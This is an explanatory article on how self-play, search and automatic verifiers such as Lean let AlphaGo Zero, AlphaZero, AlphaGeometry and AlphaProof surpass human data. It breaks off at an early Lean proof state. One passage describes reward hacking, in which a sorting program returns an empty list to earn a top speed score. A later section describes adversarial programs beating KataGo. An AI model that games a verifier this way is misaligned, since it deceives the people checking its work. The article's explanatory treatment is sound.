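# Superhuman performance in verifiable domains through self-play and search

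## What does it mean to surpass human data in a checkable domain?

Most AI systems learn first from things people have made, such as text, program code and records of expert games. In some fields, a computer can check answers without human help. It can determine who won a game of Go, whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, or how long a program takes to run. A system in such a field can produce its own attempts, keep the ones that pass and learn from them, and so reach results that appear nowhere in its human examples. Well-known cases from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, are AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games; AlphaProof, which proves theorems in a formal language; and AlphaEvolve, which looks for better algorithms by rewriting programs.

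"Superhuman" here means better than the best known human result on a stated task. A program can be superhuman at chess and bad at everything else. Surpassing human data is a slightly looser idea, because human examples usually include mediocre work as well as excellent work. A system can outperform most of the examples it learned from and still fall short of the best ones.

### The working parts

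A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. For example, a phone keyboard uses a small model to suggest the next word, and changing the model's weights changes the words it suggests.

Imitation training adjusts a model's weights so that it reproduces human-made examples. A language model predicts the next word in a passage of text, and training adjusts the weights to make the word the author actually wrote more likely. A model that has had a great deal of this training, but no training on rewards yet, is called a base model.

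Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, compares it to operant conditioning in psychology. Actions that lead to a reward become more likely, and the model learns to avoid the others. A child learns to ride a bicycle this way, since watching other cyclists is of limited help. The reward can come from anywhere, including a person who rates the model's answers, which is how developers have often trained chatbots. Outcome training, the kind that matters most in what follows, rewards a model when its result passes an automatic check, however the model got there.

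Search means generating and testing many candidates at run time. Someone who tries every key on a ring to open a door is searching, and the search is guided if they start with the keys that look right. In these systems, the guidance comes from a model or from the scores of earlier attempts. A model whose weights stay fixed throughout is called frozen.

In self-play, a system learns from games or problems it generates for itself, like a person playing both sides of a chessboard, so the opponent gets better whenever the player does.

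A verifier is a program that accepts, rejects or scores a proposed answer without human judgment. A sudoku app contains one if it turns the grid green when the solution is valid. Filling in the grid may take an hour, but checking it takes an instant. This gap makes the whole approach practical, because a system can make thousands of bad guesses if recognizing a good one takes almost no time or compute. A verifiable domain is a field with a reliable verifier that takes little compute to run and checks the results that matter. Fiction doesn't qualify just because a spellchecker can verify the spelling in a novel, since correct spelling doesn't make a novel good.

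### Two kinds of verifier

Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, gives the strictest kind of check. Leonardo de Moura launched the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to The Lean Language Reference. Here are two attempted theorems in it:

```
theorem first  : 2 + 2 = 4 := by rfl
theorem second : 2 + 2 = 5 := by rfl
```

On each line, the statement comes after the colon and the proposed proof after the `:=`. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object that must belong to that type. The command `rfl` can only prove statements with the same thing on both sides. *Beyond Booleans* (Abramov, 2025) explains that 2 + 2 and 4 both unfold by definition into the same expression, zero with "the next number after" applied four times. Lean therefore accepts the first theorem. It rejects the second because 5 has one more "next". Nobody can prove the second theorem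 without a placeholder, a bad axiom or a bug in Lean.

The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how Lean processes a typed line before accepting or rejecting it. Lean parses the text and then "elaborates" it, filling in everything the author left implicit and translating the result into a much simpler core language. A small program called the kernel then checks that the translated proof has the type the statement requires. The false theorem above never reaches this check because `rfl` fails to produce a proof. The kernel guards against a more serious failure, in which a bug elsewhere in Lean produces a faulty proof that would otherwise be accepted.

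This design suits AI because the kernel checks a proof the same way wherever it came from. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for people who write their own Lean checkers, quotes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala, who says that to believe a proof, one can ignore possible bugs in the search that found it and rely on the small checker alone. A language model can reach its proof by a lucky guess or muddled reasoning, and the theorem still follows if the kernel accepts the final object. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe the same division of labour, in which the AI explores and Lean confirms. The official kernel is in C++, and programmers have written independent versions in Rust and in Lean so that one can check another.

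When Lean accepts a proof, this guarantees only that the statement follows from the definitions and axioms in use. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and treats the gap as an extra axiom, so a careful reader has Lean list every axiom a theorem relies on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write the statement in a trusted file. A separate tool then builds the candidate proof in isolation, confirms that it proves that exact statement, and replays it through the kernel, an independent checker or both.

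Even then, somebody has to read the statement to check that it matches the intended claim. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally types "whole numbers" instead of "primes". The kernel will accept a one-line proof, but Goldbach's conjecture will still be open. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* ends its checklist by asking whether the work proves what its author claims. Autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a language such as Lean, can introduce the same kind of mistake.

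The other main kind of verifier returns a score. Suppose a verifier scores three programs for sorting a list of a million numbers. It runs each program on the same test lists, checks that the output is in order, and gives faster programs higher scores. The first program takes 2.0 seconds and the second takes 1.2 seconds, so the second scores higher. The third returns an empty list in a thousandth of a second and gets the highest score, because an empty list contains nothing out of order and the designer forgot to check that all the numbers were still there. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score from a verifier without doing what its designers wanted. If the designer adds the missing check, the third program scores zero.

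A score can guide a search better than a verdict can because it ranks partial successes. The search can start from the 1.2-second program and try to improve it, whereas a failed proof may give it much less to build on. But a proof covers every case in its statement, while tests cover only the inputs someone thought to run.

### Three departures from imitation

People often say that a system has "gone beyond human data" when they mean one of several different things.

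A system may surpass human data in the sense that it no longer relies on people for training examples. A program generates problems with solutions instead, and the model still learns by copying them. Chen and Jiang report that AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system for olympiad geometry, trained on more than 100 million synthetic problems.

Surpassing human data can also mean no longer training a model to copy human solutions. The model writes its own answers, and training adjusts its weights to favor answers that pass the check. Outcome training goes beyond human data in this sense even when people wrote all the problems, as in an ordinary textbook.

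The system may also go beyond the model only at run time. For example, a frozen model can produce ten thousand answers, from which a verifier picks out the one that works. That answer can be new to the world even though the model hasn't changed. The chance of success depends on coverage, also written pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, coverage is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 1/100, a hundred attempts give about a 63 per cent chance of success. For *p* = 1/1,000,000, they give about a one in ten thousand chance, and reaching 63 per cent takes about a million attempts.

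| Procedure | Source of the answers the model learns from | What moves the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction on human text | People | Copying |
| Training on machine-made solutions | A program | Copying |
| Outcome training on textbook problems | The model's own attempts | The verifier's verdict |
| Search with a frozen model | None | Nothing |
| Expert iteration | The model's attempts, improved by search | Copying |

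The last row shows why the categories overlap in practice. In expert iteration, search improves on the model's answers, the model trains to copy the improved answers, and the loop repeats. Each training step looks like imitation, but the model is copying the output of its own search rather than a human expert. Another mixed case is test-time training, which updates a model's weights on a single problem while the model is trying to solve it.

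This distinction also explains opinions that otherwise look contradictory. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wants machines to learn by trial and error from data they gather themselves. When he and his former student call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he is rejecting ready-made examples produced by machines.

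### The Era of Experience

The best-known case against relying on human data is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by Sutton and David Silver, a central figure in AlphaGo and its successors at DeepMind. They grant that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but hold that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot" produce superhuman intelligence across many important tasks. Several arguments support this claim, and some are stronger than others.

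Relying on human data and judgment limits a system in four ways. First, Silver and Sutton write that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system in mathematics, coding and science. Second, even an endless supply of human data would not include a theorem that nobody has proved. Third, when people score a model's answers by how good they look, the model cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton instead want "grounded" rewards, which are signals based on an action's real effects, such as an exam result or the measured strength of a material. Fourth, a system that learns by copying people also learns their mistakes. A system trained on the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics.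 People got past each of those stages by testing ideas against the world.

Their remedy is experience, meaning data that a system generates by interacting with its environment. Such data improves as the system does, whereas any fixed procedure for making synthetic examples "will quickly become outstripped". Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by working against a formal proof system, so human data still serves as a starting point. They acknowledge that earlier successes in reinforcement learning, mostly in games, were confined to closed problems with precisely defined rewards and did not extend to open-ended ones. They also expect new safety risks, because systems that act for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and moving away from human ways of thinking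 may make them harder to interpret.

Silver has since taken a stronger position against learning from human data. He left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by Huang and Lin as investors in the company, summarizes its plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." Kahn reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Many researchers doubt that abandoning human data entirely is necessary. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that some at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, think language models can still make substantial progress.

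### The argument in four premises

Narrowed to verifiable domains, and with an economic step added, the thesis becomes an argument about what developers will do:

1. Results beyond the human best are worth a great deal, to science and to business.
2. Copying human work cannot reach them.
3. Search with a model that only copies cannot reach them either, or costs far more.
4. Developers who can reach such results by training for them will therefore do so.

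If all four premises hold, training that departs from imitation is unavoidable in these domains. "Unavoidable" here is a prediction about how people will respond to incentives. A law or an agreement among developers could in principle make the fourth premise false, even if the other three remained true.

The second premise is stronger than it may seem, because it has to hold despite any gains from combining many people's work. A quiz team that always goes with the majority can outscore its best member, and a model trained on the work of millions might gain in a similar way.

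The third premise is needed because if a frozen base model with enough search could match the results of outcome training at an affordable price, a developer could get the same discoveries without that training. Silver and Sutton's definition of reinforcement learning obscures this option because it includes systems that adapt to feedback without changing their weights. The argument here depends on a narrower definition, in which training on outcomes changes the model's weights.

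## What did Go and chess show about learning with and without human examples?

Researchers have built strong Go and chess programs both with and without human examples, so the two games offer good early evidence on whether copying people can lead to superhuman results. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess, so no computer can check every continuation in either game.

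Chess programs became superhuman without self-play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching a huge number of positions and scoring them with a formula based on grandmasters' knowledge. In Go, search with hand-built knowledge only got programs to a strong amateur level.

### AlphaGo copied people first

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo learned in three stages. In the first stage, the developers trained a policy network, a model that gives each legal move a probability, to copy human moves in 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. It picked the human's move 57 per cent of the time in games it had not seen. In the second stage, a copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and training raised the probability of the moves it made in games it won.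 The self-play network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original network.

The last stage produced a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. Training it on whole human games worked poorly because consecutive positions differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network memorized games instead of learning to judge positions. The developers fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

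AlphaGo used the networks to guide a search, and beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

AlphaGo benefited from both human examples and self-play. Its search worked better when the network trained to copy human moves suggested candidate moves than when the stronger self-play network did. Silver and colleagues guess that this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas the self-play network had concentrated on a single best one. The value network, which judged positions, worked better when it learned from the self-play network's games.

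### One step of AlphaGo Zero's search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games. It uses a single network with two outputs: a probability for each move, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The network's weights start random, so its first games are nonsense. The developers gave it the rules, a scoring procedure, the grid shape of the board and the fact that rotated or reflected Go positions are equivalent.

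The program chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search. Picture the current position as the trunk of a tree, with a branch for each legal move, and more branches growing from each new position. A simulation starts at the trunk and follows branches until it reaches a position the search has not examined. At each fork, it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*T* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

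Here *Q*(*a*) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, and *P*(*a*) is the probability the network gave the move before any search. *N*(*a*) counts how often earlier simulations took the move, and *T* is the total of these counts over all moves at that fork. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network gave a high probability but that earlier simulations rarely took.

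Suppose there are three legal moves, *c* is 1, and the search has run 100 simulations:

| Move | Network's probability *P* | Visits *N* | Average value *Q* | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | −0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

Move A has the best average, but its bonus has shrunk because the search has tried it so often. The next simulation therefore takes B, then keeps choosing moves by the same formula until it reaches a new position, which the search adds to the tree. If the network values that position at 0.45, B now has 20 visits and an average of (19 × 0.05 + 0.45) / 20 = 0.07. B's total rises to 0.21, so the following simulation tries it again. A bad result would have lowered B's average and made the search more likely to try another move.

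During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then converted each move's share of the visits into a probability. If moves A, B and C received 480, 1,040 and 80 visits, their search probabilities would be 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. In this example, the network initially rated A highest, but the search put B ahead. To vary the games, the program chose its first 30 moves at random according to the search probabilities and added noise to the network's own move probabilities at the root of the search tree.

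### Learning from its own search

AlphaGo Zero played both sides until the game ended, and the rules gave the result *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. For positions sampled from these games, training adjusted the network's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + a penalty for large weights

The first term compares the network's value *v* with the result. If the network valued a position at 0.1, the term is 0.81 if the player went on to win and 1.21 if the player lost. The second term, summed over all legal moves, compares the network's probabilities *p* with the search's probabilities *π*. In the example, it starts at 1.07 and reaches its minimum of 0.79 when the network matches the search. The penalty makes the network less likely to memorize its training data.

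The second term trains the network to copy the search's moves, whether the game was won or lost. Results affect the network's moves indirectly, because they train the value output, better values steer later searches towards better moves, and the network learns to copy those moves.

This is the expert iteration loop from the previous section. Anthony, Tian and Barber developed it independently in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. They called the slow tree search the expert and the fast network that copies it the apprentice.

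In their experiments, the apprentice played about as well as the expert after training on its moves, winning 87 of 162 games. The improvement came when they put the apprentice inside the search to suggest moves. This combination beat the original search in 97 per cent of games. The network made the search about twice as slow, but the extra time doesn't explain the gain, because the original search won only 56 per cent of games when given twice as many simulations. The combined search could then serve as a new expert for the apprentice to copy.

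Anthony and colleagues also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a standard method that learns from game results without search during training. Both started from the same network, and expert iteration learned stronger play faster. On a small 9-by-9 board, a version trained from scratch beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, in 75.3 per cent of games when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. A newer MoHex, which they couldn't obtain, was considerably stronger.

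A model trained by copying can surpass its first teacher, as long as search keeps improving the player it copies.

### How much did the human games matter?

Silver and colleagues tested the value of human examples fairly directly. They trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games from the KGS server and gave it a similar search. After three days of training, it correctly predicted 54.3 per cent of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0 per cent for AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network. Predicting human moves better did not make it the stronger player, and AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

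Because both players searched, this result supports the premise that search with a model that only copies can't match a model trained on outcomes. But the human-trained network learned from amateur games, and professional games were used only for testing, so the result is weaker evidence about copying the best players. Both players also used similar searches, so the match doesn't show how much extra search the human-trained network would have needed to catch up.

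After the three-day run of 4.9 million self-play games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The developers then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means about a 75 per cent chance of winning.

| Program | Learned from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
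| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | No | 5,185 |
| The same AlphaGo Zero network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. The two programs used the same learning algorithm and network design, but Master started by copying human games, and it kept board features that people had designed by hand and an older way of evaluating positions. Any of these differences could have held Master back, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human examples.

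Master began by imitating human examples, continued with self-play, and became far stronger than any professional. Its success weakens the case for excluding human data altogether. The Go results favor training that goes beyond human examples at some point, but they give much weaker support to the plan of Silver's new company to do without imitation from the start.

The last row of the table shows how much search adds to playing strength. Without search, the network that had learned from 29 million games rated slightly below the program that beat Fan Hui. Search raised its rating by 2,130 points. Training had made the network excellent at guiding the search, but it needed the search to play at a superhuman level.

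### AlphaZero and the return of Stockfish

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It no longer relied on Go's symmetries, and it allowed for draws by predicting the expected result instead of the chance of winning. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random weights.

The first account of AlphaZero, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), reported a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine. Each program had exactly one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. The Chessprogramming wiki notes that critics objected to the playing conditions and that AlphaZero may have had better hardware.

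The final 2018 paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, answered much of this criticism with a longer and fairer match against Stockfish. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on the kind of hardware used in computer chess championships. After about nine hours of training, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won 91.2 per cent of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, and 61 per cent against a version of AlphaGo Zero.

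AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. Its neural network let AlphaZero ignore most moves and search the promising ones. AlphaZero rediscovered common human openings, and in several games it sacrificed pieces for a long-term advantage.

During those nine hours, 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips generated games. Self-play removed the need for human examples, but it required a great deal of computing power.

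Stockfish has since retaken the lead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17 as a conventional search-based engine that now supplements its hand-written evaluation of positions with a neural network. AlphaZero's victory therefore showed that self-play from nothing was enough to beat the best engine of its day, but not that it was the best way to build a chess engine.

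### Can a copy outplay its teachers?

The Go network trained on human games lost, but in other experiments imitation has worked better than one might expect. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to continue written records of chess games, with no self-play and no reward for winning. They found that it could sometimes play better than every player whose games it had learned from.

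Zhang and colleagues' explanation involves temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it learned in training. At lower temperatures, it picks the most likely move more often. They prove that lowering the temperature can be enough for a model to surpass the players it learned from.

For example, if 40 per cent of players find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly among six mistakes, with 10 per cent choosing each, a model that copies them perfectly plays the best move 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1. Temperature *τ* raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales them to add up to 1. At *τ* = 0.5, the best move's share becomes 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73 per cent. Near zero, the model plays it almost every time. Even the best player in the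 group makes some mistakes, and the model can avoid them if most of the group does.

As with the quiz team in the previous section, this works only if the players' mistakes differ. If 45 per cent of them fall for the same trap and 40 per cent find the best move, lowering the temperature makes the model fall for the trap every time. Averaging also can't produce a brilliant move that hardly anyone in the data would consider.

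The Transcendence result only slightly weakens the premise that copying human work can't produce results beyond the human best, because outplaying every player in a collection of games is easier than outplaying the world champion.

Copying a chess engine's judgments gets much further. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., DeepMind, 2024), first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, describes a transformer trained on about 15 billion of Stockfish's judgments of how good a move was, from a dataset of 10 million games. The model picks moves without search and reached a blitz rating of 2,895 on the website Lichess. That is grandmaster level, although Lichess ratings aren't comparable with the engine ratings above.

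The searchless chess model learned to copy judgments that Stockfish, not humans, had produced by searching. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the method as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. The search happened before training instead of during play. Somebody still had to build a superhuman search engine first, so searchless chess is a poor counterexample to the claim that going beyond human data requires search or outcome training.

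Copying did preserve much of Stockfish's skill. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same setup but represented the engine's evaluations differently, and tested the models on 10,000 chess puzzles. Its best model did about as well as a version of AlphaZero that ran 400 simulations per move. However, Ruoss and colleagues could not copy Stockfish perfectly, and they found that strong play appeared only with enough data and a large enough model.

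A program can also use search while staying close to human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a model to imitate people, then added a search that was penalized for choosing moves to which the model assigned low probability. In chess and Go, the result played better than imitation alone and predicted human moves more accurately. These programs were not meant to surpass AlphaZero, though, and the penalty would tend to rule out moves that no person would consider.

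### Beating a superhuman program

Self-play can also leave serious gaps in a program's skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that learned by self-play. These adversaries won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The adversaries win by steering KataGo into positions where it makes terrible mistakes, even though they are not good at Go in general. The same trick works on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts can learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

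Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's core weakness persisted even in versions trained against the attack. Training on the games it had already lost did not teach it to handle the underlying kind of position.

A likely reason is that self-play only prepares a program for positions it tends to reach against itself. If neither side ever tries a strange plan, the program gets no practice at refuting it. Human opponents share many of the same habits, so a program can beat every professional it meets and still have a weakness. The rules of Go correctly determine the result of every game played, including KataGo's losses, but they provide no feedback on games that were never played.

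This limits what "superhuman" means for these systems. AlphaGo Zero's ratings describe its typical results against a particular group of opponents, and they don't guarantee that it would beat an opponent who looks for positions it plays badly. Such failures may not matter much to someone who wants one new theorem or one faster algorithm, because a verifier can reject them, but they matter a great deal if the system has to work every time.

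### Why board games suit self-play

Silver and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero's approach applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which both players see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games have exact rules, so the program can always work out which moves are legal, what position each one leads to and who has won at the end. Someone designing a drug has no such rules, and finding out what a molecule does may take months in a laboratory.

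Exact rules also let a program practice in simulation, where games are fast and mistakes have no effect outside the computer. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days without a real board or a human opponent. Exact rules help search too, because a program can try a line of play, take it back and try another.

The third advantage of self-play, which is harder to find elsewhere, is that the games stay at a useful level of difficulty without anyone having to choose it, because both sides improve together. A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game and learns little from the results. In self-play, a random player starts against another random player, so one of them wins and the program can learn from the result.

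Mathematics has exact rules, and checking a formal proof takes little computing power, but an open conjecture does not start out easy and get harder as the prover improves. A prover that begins by guessing may fail at every hard theorem it tries, and it learns very little from a thousand identical rejections. It needs problems that it can solve some of the time, and people or another program have to supply them.

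## How do AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof prove theorems?

AlphaGeometry practices on problems that a program generates from random diagrams, while AlphaProof practices on about a million human-written problems that a language model has translated into Lean. DeepMind tested both systems on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. Contestants face six problems, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours. The problems cover algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (counting and arranging things).

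### AlphaGeometry's deduction engine

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry as a language model joined to a symbolic deduction engine. The engine is a conventional program with no neural network. It starts from the facts given in a problem, applies a fixed list of geometric rules, and adds every new fact that follows. One rule is that two lines perpendicular to the same line are parallel.

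Rules like this can't do much arithmetic, so the engine also treats equal angles, ratios and distances as linear equations. Suppose a diagram contains four lengths with *p*/*q* = *q*/*r* and *s*/*r* = *p*/*s*. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into subtractions:

log *p* − log *q* = log *q* − log *r*

log *s* − log *r* = log *p* − log *s*

By the first equation, 2 log *q* equals log *p* + log *r*, and by the second, so does 2 log *s*, so *q* = *s*. The engine makes such deductions from all its equations at once with Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations. It then passes *q* = *s* back to the geometric rules, which may produce new equations. The two components take turns until neither can add anything, usually within a few minutes on ordinary processors.

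### Why extra points are hard to find

The engine can only reason about points that are already in the diagram, and many proofs need more. For example, given a triangle ABC with AB = AC, the engine runs out of new facts before it can prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If someone adds D, the midpoint of BC, then triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so their matching angles are equal, including those at B and C. D is an auxiliary construction, meaning something that the proof uses but the problem doesn't mention.

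The choice of points to add is unlimited. Any segment has a midpoint, any two circles may cross, and each new point makes further constructions possible. Even with only 100 sensible constructions at each stage, a proof that needs three would have a million candidates, and the engine would have to run on each one. AlphaGeometry's solution to Problem 3 from the 2015 olympiad adds three points.

Earlier programs used templates written by experts to choose constructions. Trinh and colleagues wanted a model to learn this skill from examples, but very few human geometry proofs exist in a form a computer can check.

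### A hundred million theorems from random diagrams

A program generates AlphaGeometry's training examples by working backwards. It draws a random diagram, such as a triangle with AB = AC and the midpoint D of BC. A deduction engine derives everything it can from the diagram, including that the angles at B and C are equal. The program then traces this fact back through the proof to find the premises it depends on. The proof uses D, but the claim about the angles can be stated without it, so the program removes D from the statement and adds "construct D, the midpoint of BC" to the proof. This produces a problem that needs an extra point, together with its solution.

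The program also checks whether the extra points are necessary by deleting them and running the engine again. If the engine still reaches the conclusion without a point, that point wasn't needed.

Trinh and colleagues ran this process on 100,000 processors for 72 hours. After removing duplicates, they had about 100 million theorems with proofs, of which 9 million used an auxiliary construction. The longest proof had 247 steps. The process rediscovered some known theorems, but none of the 30 olympiad problems in their test set.

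They then trained a language model with 151 million weights on these examples, written out as text with the premises first, then the conclusion, then the proof. The model learned to predict the next word, first on all 100 million proofs and then on the 9 million with auxiliary constructions. It never received a reward for solving a problem. AlphaGeometry therefore still learned by imitation, but not from human proofs. People did write the engine's rules and the list of constructions used to generate the random diagrams.

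### How much did the language model add?

To solve a new problem, AlphaGeometry runs the engine first. If the engine fails, the language model suggests a point to add, and the engine runs again on the larger diagram. The program repeats this for at most 16 rounds, exploring many sets of constructions in parallel and keeping the 512 most promising at each round. A wrong suggestion only wastes time, because the engine has to derive the conclusion before the program reports a proof.

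| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with human-designed construction rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, trained only on the 9 million proofs with constructions | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, without the extra training on those 9 million | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

An average IMO gold medallist would solve 25.9 of these problems, counting partial marks as fractions of a problem. The row with 21 shows that the model picks better constructions if it has also studied the engine's routine proofs, presumably because a new point helps only if the engine can deduce something from it. AlphaGeometry also solved 21 problems when it was trained on a fifth of the data, and 21 in a separate test when it kept only 8 sets of constructions instead of 512.

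Later work casts doubt on whether the language model is as essential as these scores suggest. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) re-tested Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s. It gives every point coordinates, turns the problem into polynomial equations and checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Trinh and colleagues had credited it with solving 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it, even though their software couldn't express four of the problems. On a laptop with a limit of five minutes per problem, Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's deduction engine together solved 21. Wu's method and the full AlphaGeometry together solved 27. However, Wu's method doesn't produce a proof that people can follow.

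Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, removed the language model altogether. Adding random points solved 25 problems, the same number as AlphaGeometry. Favoring points where at least three lines or circles meet in an accurate drawing solved 28. Three lines rarely meet at one point by accident, so there is often a reason when they do. Duan and colleagues also report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong, which would lower its score to 24.

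Their deduction engine runs about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, so some of the gain may come from making more attempts. Still, AlphaGeometry's score doesn't show that learning is necessary to reach this level in olympiad geometry. If checking a guess takes only a second or two, random guessing can solve many problems. The test also has only 30 problems, and Duan and colleagues found that most of them are fairly easy by olympiad standards.

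### AlphaGeometry 2

In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) improved nearly every part of the system. Its language can now express 88 per cent of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66 per cent, because it also covers moving points and linear equations between angles or distances. The new engine took an average of 3.4 seconds on a set of hard problems, compared with nearly 20 minutes for the old one.

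The engine can also handle two names for the same point. Suppose lines *a* and *b* cross at X, and we want to prove that X lies on a certain circle. It may be easier to construct a point X′ where *a* meets the circle and prove that X′ lies on *b*. Then X and X′ are both where *a* crosses *b*, so they are the same point, and X is on the circle.

For AlphaGeometry 2, Chervonyi and colleagues trained larger models, based on Google's Gemini, on about 300 million synthetic theorems. The system runs several searches in parallel, which share any facts they prove about the original diagram. It solved 42 of 50 problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 27 for the original AlphaGeometry and 40.9 for an average gold medallist.

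Much of this still depends on search. Chervonyi and colleagues tested their models on 26 problems that need auxiliary constructions. With the same weights, the model solved 2 problems using only its most likely suggestion, without search, and 9 when 32 suggestions were sampled. Sampling more suggestions raises coverage, the chance that at least one is good, and the engine needs only one because it discards the rest.

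AlphaGeometry 2 also learned by next-word prediction, and Chervonyi and colleagues list reinforcement learning only as a possible way to solve the remaining problems. Plane geometry is unusual because its deduction engine can produce unlimited worked solutions on its own. No comparable engine exists for algebra or number theory, so a system for those subjects has to find its own proofs.

### A Lean proof as a series of moves

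AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean. People usually write Lean proofs with tactics, which are short commands that each carry out a step of the argument. After each tactic, Lean displays the current state, which lists the known facts and what is left to prove. Suppose the theorem is that *n*(*n* + 1) is even for every whole number *n* from 0 up. The starting state is:

```
n : ℕ
⊢ Even (n * (n + 1))
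```

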